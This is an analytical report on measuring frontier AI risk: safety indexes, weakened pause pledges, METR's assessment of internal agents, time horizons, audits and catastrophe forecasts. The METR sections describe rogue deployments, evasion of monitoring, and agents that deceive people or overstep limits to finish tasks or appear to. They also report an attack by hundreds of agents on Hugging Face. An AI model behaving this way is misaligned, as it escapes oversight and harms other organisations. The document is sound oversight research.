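Both the rise and the fall may partly reflect changes in how the scores were produced rather than changes in company practice. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information, and companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added new companies. Several companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, by 5 points at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, but the new indicators may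 have been harder to satisfy. The clearest evidence of decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Where the rankings agree

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework score | Stanford's transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Middle group |
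| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Middle group |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No framework | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework | Middle group |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No framework | Bottom group |

All three put Anthropic at or above OpenAI, and xAI well behind both. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute's experts assign their own grades but, for the safety frameworks domain, use SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied.

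Most of the differences come from what each index counts. Meta scores narrowly higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's index because Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and commits more firmly to monitoring after release. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on the institute's index, which also counts safety research and testing. DeepSeek fails the institute's index but is in the middle group of Stanford's, with Anthropic and Google, because a company can be fairly open about how it built a model while doing little to make it safe.

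### The retreat from pledges to pause

In the July 2026 edition, the panel reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to specified danger levels. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary. Version 3 of its framework, released in February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already pose.

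OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases. It may do so only if it publicly acknowledges the change, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers' safeguards. The panel also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

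The experts fear a race to the bottom, in which each company uses another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. The case for conditional pledges is that a lone pause may achieve little. In the earlier example of three companies that each carry a 1% monthly risk, if one paused and the others carried on unchanged, the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall only from about 30% to about 21%. If the others took over its customers and sped up, the benefit would shrink and could disappear.

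In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a coordinated pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that such a pause would require several companies in several countries to stop at the same time under verifiable terms, and that nobody has defined what would trigger or end it.

Pledges affect risk only if companies keep them, and nobody can know whether these companies would have kept theirs. The removal of the pledges is therefore uncertain evidence that risk has risen. It is much better evidence that companies have become less willing to bind themselves, and it became public before any catastrophe.

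The grades barely reflected the retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the safety framework grade rose from C+ to B- for Anthropic and from D+ to C- for Meta, stayed at C+ for OpenAI, and fell from C+ to C for Google DeepMind. The experts credited improvements in other areas, such as Anthropic's more detailed risk tiers and its promise of a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

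A dated list of specific commitments, with every change in wording, would have shown the retreat from them more clearly than any average grade. SaferAI's researchers found similar weakening in earlier frameworks and complained that outsiders can't easily tell sensible revision from backsliding without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

### Is paperwork safety?

The July 2026 edition came out in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The institute had just ranked OpenAI highest in risk assessment, with a C+ for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Readers could not tell from the grade that hundreds of OpenAI's agents could break into another company.

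The experts' written comments were more useful than their grades. They noted that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. This weakness was relevant to the attack because most of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased model. The experts identified it using evidence from before the attack, but the average grade did not show it.

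Defenders of such grades can reply that practices are a leading indicator, since a company that stops testing for biological risks has become more dangerous even if nobody has misused its models yet. The AI Security Institute's finding about defensive effort somewhat supports this argument. But that finding concerns work on real defences, whereas framework scores measure written promises. Stelling and colleagues state that it is an assumption that better frameworks are linked to lower risk.

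Researchers could test the assumption by checking whether companies with better grades also have models that are harder to jailbreak or that misbehave less often on identical tasks. The test would be weak at first, because with nine companies the correlation between the two rankings would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and a rich company might do better on both because it has more staff. Repeating the comparison after each edition would be more informative, especially if a company's grade fell before its test results got worse.

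### How to earn a better grade

The institute's web page for the edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), lists ways companies could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as stronger whistleblower protection, would be real improvements. Publishing a framework could be one only if the company follows it. The institute cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume their official statements are true.

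Half of the ten information-sharing indicators concern whether a company has signed, endorsed or submitted something. One of these is whether it answered the institute's own survey, which takes much less work than making a model safer. Meta did not answer the survey in 2025 but did in 2026, and its information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell from C to D. Other things changed at both companies, so the survey may explain only part of these changes.

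Effort also affects the transparency scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports and six whose reports the researchers wrote. The three highest scorers all wrote their own, while the researchers wrote the reports for the three lowest. This matters less for a transparency index, because a company that discloses more just to raise its score is still doing what the index is meant to encourage.

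California's fines also apply to a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. SaferAI discourages this by giving frameworks lower scores for vague language, but a company has far more reason to avoid a fine than to avoid losing a percentage point.

The grades come out fairly quickly but can still be out of date. The institute published the July 2026 edition within two months of its evidence cutoff, though a change that a company makes just after a cutoff can be missing from the grades for more than half a year. The transparency index took a year to produce, and some of the models it covered already had successors when it came out in December 2025. SaferAI's score for Anthropic is for a framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

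### A campaigner as examiner

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, so it is not a neutral examiner. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI models, as TIME noted when the first index appeared. Its website has news of its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation alongside the press release for the December 2025 grades, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, so companies can earn credit for supporting one of its campaigns.

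Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns. It also reports that Mistral, which came last, argues that the approach penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. However, customers can also remove controls, and developers of open-weight models can still publish safety frameworks.

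A panel of worried experts would probably grade every company harshly, which affects the grades themselves more than the companies' ranking. A sceptic could therefore dismiss the Fs and still accept that Anthropic publishes more about its tests than Mistral does. Sceptics could also check SaferAI's scores line by line, or rely on simple facts, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy.

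Pessimists have their own reasons to discount a better grade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has sat on all four panels, wants proof that the annual risk of losing control of AI is as low as one in 100 million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. A letter grade can't be converted into such a figure. In his comments on the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Russell suggested that the current approach to building AI may never be able to support the necessary guarantees. Someone who holds that view could think the danger was growing even if every company's grade rose from a C to a B.

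## Outside assessments of risk inside AI companies

The experts who grade AI companies rely mostly on published documents, so they learn little about models that companies use only internally. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models and how fast the models were improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

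### Means, motive and opportunity

METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own although nobody at the company has approved it or knows about it. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

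METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of what their agents did to judge whether the agents had the means for a rogue deployment. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would need.

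The evidence on agents' motives came largely from incidents like those METR catalogues. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on behavioural benchmarks, which companies often cite as evidence of better alignment.

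As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and a determined person could get around some of it. But the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors could read that reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

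"Plausibly" here means that METR could not rule out such a deployment, not that it found one or thought one likely. The reassuring half of the conclusion depended heavily on what agents could not yet do, and that kind of reassurance weakens with each new model. Safeguards that could hold against more capable agents would provide more lasting reassurance.

The attack on Hugging Face two months after publication partly supported the warning. Hundreds of agents coordinated without OpenAI's knowledge, but OpenAI had launched them itself, so this was not strictly a rogue deployment. The attack is a poor test of whether agents could survive a determined shutdown, because these agents' main aim was apparently to pass an exercise.

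### Waiting for a second edition

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, its homepage featured its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and a new assessment of Anthropic, but no second Frontier Risk Report. A single edition can't show a trend, although METR expects one.

Repeated assessments of whole companies would track a trend in risk better than tests at release. A release test covers one model on a date that the company chooses. It can miss models that staff have been using internally for months, such as the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company can also give its agents more access, or relax its monitoring, without releasing anything. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described the aim of assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results across the industry. The combined result matters because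 society accepts risk from all the companies together, as AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, points out.

Two editions are comparable only if METR uses the same definition of a rogue deployment, depth of access and redaction rules in both, or explains how any change affected the results. The comparison also depends on which companies take part. If the company with the weakest monitoring dropped out, the next edition could describe better monitoring across the industry even though no company had improved. METR could avoid this by also giving separate results for the companies that took part both times.

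The conclusion also needs a finer scale, because agents could become much more or much less dangerous while "plausibly" remained the right word. METR's findings already suggest one:

| Could internal agents do this? | February–March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start a small rogue deployment | Plausibly |
| Hide a large one from an active investigation | No |
| Keep one running against a high-priority shutdown effort | No |

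If the second answer changed to "plausibly", the danger would clearly have grown. If the first answer changed to "no" while agents became more capable, that would be good evidence that safeguards had improved faster than capability.

### Time horizons and the ceiling they hit

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

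p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 8 hours and b at 1, the model would have an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work unattended for 8 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

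METR can estimate a model's horizon, h, only if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. The best models now fail very few, so a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* reports only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so a company could raise its model's horizon noticeably by training it to pass one or two more of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI points out that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

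The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

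Changing the tasks affects even the measured rate of growth. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR (2026) acknowledged that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. Over the nine months between a first assessment in March and a second in December, those doubling times imply growth of about 5.6 and 8.2 times. If a model was at the 16-hour limit in March, its successor in December would be at roughly 90 to 130 hours, and few organizations can afford to pay human testers to complete many timed tasks of that length.

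Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

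The most objective part of a risk assessment used to be models' clear failures on long tasks, which gave an assessor reason to think they couldn't sustain a rogue deployment. Once models pass nearly every test, the assessor has to rely more on judgement. A model's time horizon on software tasks is also a poor measure of its skill at stealth, because horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. In one comparison by METR (2026), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

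### What METR could not insist on

METR acknowledged weaknesses in its pilot. Any company could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, and the public would not have known that it had taken part. Companies from the first edition will find it harder to leave the next one unnoticed, because readers know who they are, but readers still might not learn why a company had left.

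Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. METR said it was less willing to contest redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, though readers would need them to see which company was improving.

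The companies could not veto the public report, however. They received a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval. METR's later work on Anthropic shows how much such terms can vary:

| Publication in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact its own non-public information, but not block the report |
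| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October | Only the company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Assessment of AI's effect on research speed, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was lightweight and arranged under older terms. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for the November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.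 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, so readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

Outside evaluators' access is still improving. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team has six members and nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

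Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. These ties give people who already distrust AI companies a reason not to take METR's reassurance on trust. They don't show that any finding is wrong, though, and METR has published conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own.

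### Audits by law and by pledge

Legally required audits would depend less on companies' goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies subject to the law could not quietly withdraw, as they could from METR's pilot. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and METR expected the danger to grow within months.

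The White House accord of September 2026 works faster but is voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that the four companies in METR's pilot, plus Nvidia and SpaceX, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. A pledge to hire an auditor doesn't settle what the auditor may see or publish, which is where METR's engagements differed most.

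Auditors also need standards to check against. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes this point in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), and argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objected that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal rules depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. An auditor could also find that a company had fully followed its safety framework even though its risk had risen that year.

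Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and notice if an assessor was incompetent or too friendly to the company. Companies could also copy each other's safety methods, which they now struggle to do because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward. The main obstacle to publication, as the November redactions show, is that the evidence that would best explain the risk may also be commercially valuable.

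Who chooses and pays the assessor also matters. Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they examine. METR is better placed than most because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August funding update. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that the government accredit assessors and eventually assign one to each area of risk, which would keep companies from choosing a lenient one.

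### Internal scores on a fixed calendar

Cotra has also proposed that each company publish its highest internal benchmark score at fixed intervals, such as every three months, as Mogensen and Stockton explain in *Beyond benchmarks*. This disclosure is simpler and requires no judgement about risk. Companies usually announce benchmark scores when they release a model, so a company could keep a far better model to itself while the public saw only modest progress.

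This could make public figures much more current. If horizons double every 89 to 109 days, a quarterly figure would be, at worst, about half the true one. If a company instead kept its best model secret for nine months, the public figure would be too low by a factor of roughly 6 to 8.

A fixed calendar prevents a company from choosing the date, but staff could still manipulate the result by testing the best model with too little computing power or by excluding it as an unfinished experiment. The rules would have to specify the benchmark, the amount of computing power and which models to include, and someone with inside access would have to check that the company followed them.

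Capability scores would show how fast capability was growing, but that is only one part of the risk. Cotra therefore also wants companies to publish the share of their code changes that were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This share is more directly related to loss of control because it tracks how far people have withdrawn from checking the work. Unlike capability scores, it could fall if a company put people back in charge of the work.

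Companies may object that such figures would help their competitors. A third party could publish only an industry average, but there are so few leading companies that people could probably guess which one had caused a change. A government agency could collect the figures in confidence, as central banks do with data on financial risk. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret them in time or convince the public of a danger that nobody else could see.

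### Putting a number on each company's risk

The AI Futures Project wants assessors to go further and estimate the existential risk each company poses as a probability, which the government would cap at 1% a month. According to the think tank CFG, governments already define acceptable levels of risk in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, and developers there must show that their products are safe enough. A published probability would be the most direct indicator, because it would be an estimate of the risk itself.

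A cap on companies in one country might not make the world safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that adopts a monthly cap while a rival keeps racing. The cap lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the global probability, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets the rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The result depends on assumed numbers, but it means that risk could fall at every assessed company while total risk rose.

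The proposal also depends on whether a second assessor would reach roughly the same figure. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic's August report, is a partial test because METR and Anthropic worked from the same private document. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

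Much of that disagreement was about how to describe a number close to a threshold. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's private estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from figures in the private report. Readers can therefore agree on a measurement to within a few per cent and still disagree about whether it is cause for alarm.

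A probability of catastrophe would be much harder to reproduce than a research speed. Suppose that a catastrophe requires agents that are capable of a lasting rogue deployment, that attempt one in a given month, and that get past the safeguards. Two assessors give these invented estimates:

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are capable of it | 20% | 60% |
| If so, they attempt it this month | 5% | 15% |
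| If so, safeguards fail | 10% | 30% |
| Monthly risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The assessors differ by a factor of three at each step, which is modest for questions this uncertain, but their results differ by a factor of 27. Under a 1% cap, A would let the company continue and B would stop it. If their disagreements were equally large but independent, they would partly cancel out, and the typical gap would be closer to a factor of seven, which could still put two assessors on opposite sides of the cap.

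It would take a very long time to learn from experience which assessor was right. By the same calculation as for quiet years, ruling out a constant risk of 1% a month at the 95% confidence level would take 298 months (almost 25 years) without a catastrophe.

The government could measure how much assessors disagree before relying on their risk estimates. Two teams would examine the same company with the same access, and each would record its estimates for every step before seeing the other's. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, so a trial could draw on existing expertise. Close agreement would not prove the estimates correct, because assessors from the same small community may make the same mistakes. Wide disagreement would be easier to interpret, because a fall from 2% to 1% in one team's estimate would mean little if another team could have estimated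 0.1% for the same company in the same month.

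## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and markets

One person's probability estimate is of little use if an equally careful colleague could have given one 27 times as high. Forecasting surveys ask many people the same question and publish a figure from the middle of their answers. Forecasts are the only indicators in regular public use that are expressed as a probability of catastrophe, which makes them easy to quote but very hard to check.

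### How a panel turns opinions into a number

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. The panel has 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the American public, and 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and in the first three surveys the median expert spent 44 minutes on each.

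People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of respondents. The institute gives underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, but doing so hardly changed the results. Weighting also can't correct for differences within a group. For example, worried employees of AI companies may be keener to take part than their colleagues.

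The institute usually reports the median, the answer with as many people above it as below. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 60%. The median is 2% and the mean is 13.5%. If the last expert moved to 90%, the mean would rise to 19.5% and the median would stay at 2%, so one extreme answer can't determine the published figure. But the median would also be 2% if that expert had said 6%, so it doesn't show that one expert in five expects disaster. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention might want to know that.

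A standing panel asks the same people repeatedly, so a change of mind can't be confused with a change of respondents, as it can in occasional surveys. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date for human-level AI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years, and it is unclear whether this reflected real learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the first comparison of its panel's answers over time. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the average expectation rose by 0.20 of a level among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

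### The forecasts of May and June 2026

The panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophic risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Members most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

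Experts give such an event, if it happens, a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying these figures by the 62% chance that it happens gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Readers can therefore start to check this forecast against events fairly soon.

The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Members answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

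| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, from any cause, at 15% and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI.

Both sets of figures describe an "AI disaster", but the threshold for one is 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Depending on which set it used, a newspaper could correctly report that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they think it very unlikely. The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its results don't reflect any effect the attack had on members' views. Asking the same members the same questions again would show that effect.

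### Faster progress can hide better safety

The total probability of catastrophe depends on how dangerous each scenario is and on how likely each one is. Suppose that only the slow and rapid scenarios exist, and that rapid progress has a 20% chance. With the panel's medians for 2100, the total is:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If a run of impressive new models raises the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the total becomes 5.2%, although AI is no more dangerous in either scenario than before. The last two rows of the table use invented figures for the risk in the rapid scenario:

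| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Faster progress, same safety | 40% | 10% | 2% | 5.2% |
| Faster progress, better safety | 40% | 6% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Slower progress, worse safety | 5% | 14% | 2% | 2.6% |

In the third row, researchers have cut the danger of rapid progress by two fifths, but the total has not changed. In the fourth, the total has fallen even though safety has got worse. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens, separates the two causes. It therefore measures progress on safety better than the total does, though the total still matters to everyone who faces the risk.

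Strictly, medians can't be combined in this way, because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another. Here are three invented experts:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Expert B | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| Expert C | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% |

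Combining the medians gives 3.6%, about half the median of the experts' own totals. Calculating a total for each person first and then taking the median avoids this error. The institute did this when it worked out AI's share of all catastrophic risk.

Conditional forecasts have to be repeated with care. Suppose someone in 2026 puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% and thinks it is spread evenly over the years. After ten uneventful years, the same person would put it at about 3%, because fewer years remain. Asking about the next ten years each time would avoid this false improvement.

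Forecasters also account for what they expect governments to do. In Wave 9, some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed 10% of humanity. If such laws became more likely, the forecast would fall even if the models were as dangerous as before. Making the forecast conditional on a stated policy, as well as on the speed of progress, would separate the effect of expected laws from changes in how dangerous the models are.

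### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on how far to trust such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could revise their answers. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the medians for AI:

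| | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |

The institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. AI experts put that risk about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. A later adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters had much the same result.

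Who took part may partly explain the difference. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote the tournament report as finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, whereas the median expert in the newer panel gave 10% in 2026, even assuming rapid progress. The lower figure may not mean that risk is falling, because the two groups contain different people and the panel's weighting gives those with ties to effective altruism only about 12% of the total weight.

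### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares experts and superforecasters on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at their forecasts for three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across all four outcomes, the average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. The two groups were about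 equally accurate overall because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. For catastrophic risk, the no-change rule would give a probability of zero every year, including the year a catastrophe happened.

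The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Sceptics therefore can't cite a better record to support the lower estimates, and pessimists can't cite the surprises in AI as proof of the higher ones.

The newer panel also seems to underestimate how fast AI improves. In spring 2026, its median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to have an 80% chance of success on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. In late 2025, most members had also underestimated near-term progress on a benchmark of hard programming tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

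Forecasters made the opposite mistake about AI's practical help. Before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them:

| Novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
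| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. The two kinds of error suggest that people expect models to pass tests later than they do, and expect passing to change more than it does. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on both judgments, and nobody can tell whether the errors cancel out.

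### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a penalty of 0.16 if they forecast 20%, 0.20 if they forecast 0% and 0.25 if they forecast 50%.

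Rewarding accuracy does not work for forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100. The outcome will be known too late to reward most of today's forecasters, and an extinction would leave nobody to reward. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes this dilemma as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. It recommends combining questions that events will settle clearly with questions that matter more but are hard to settle.

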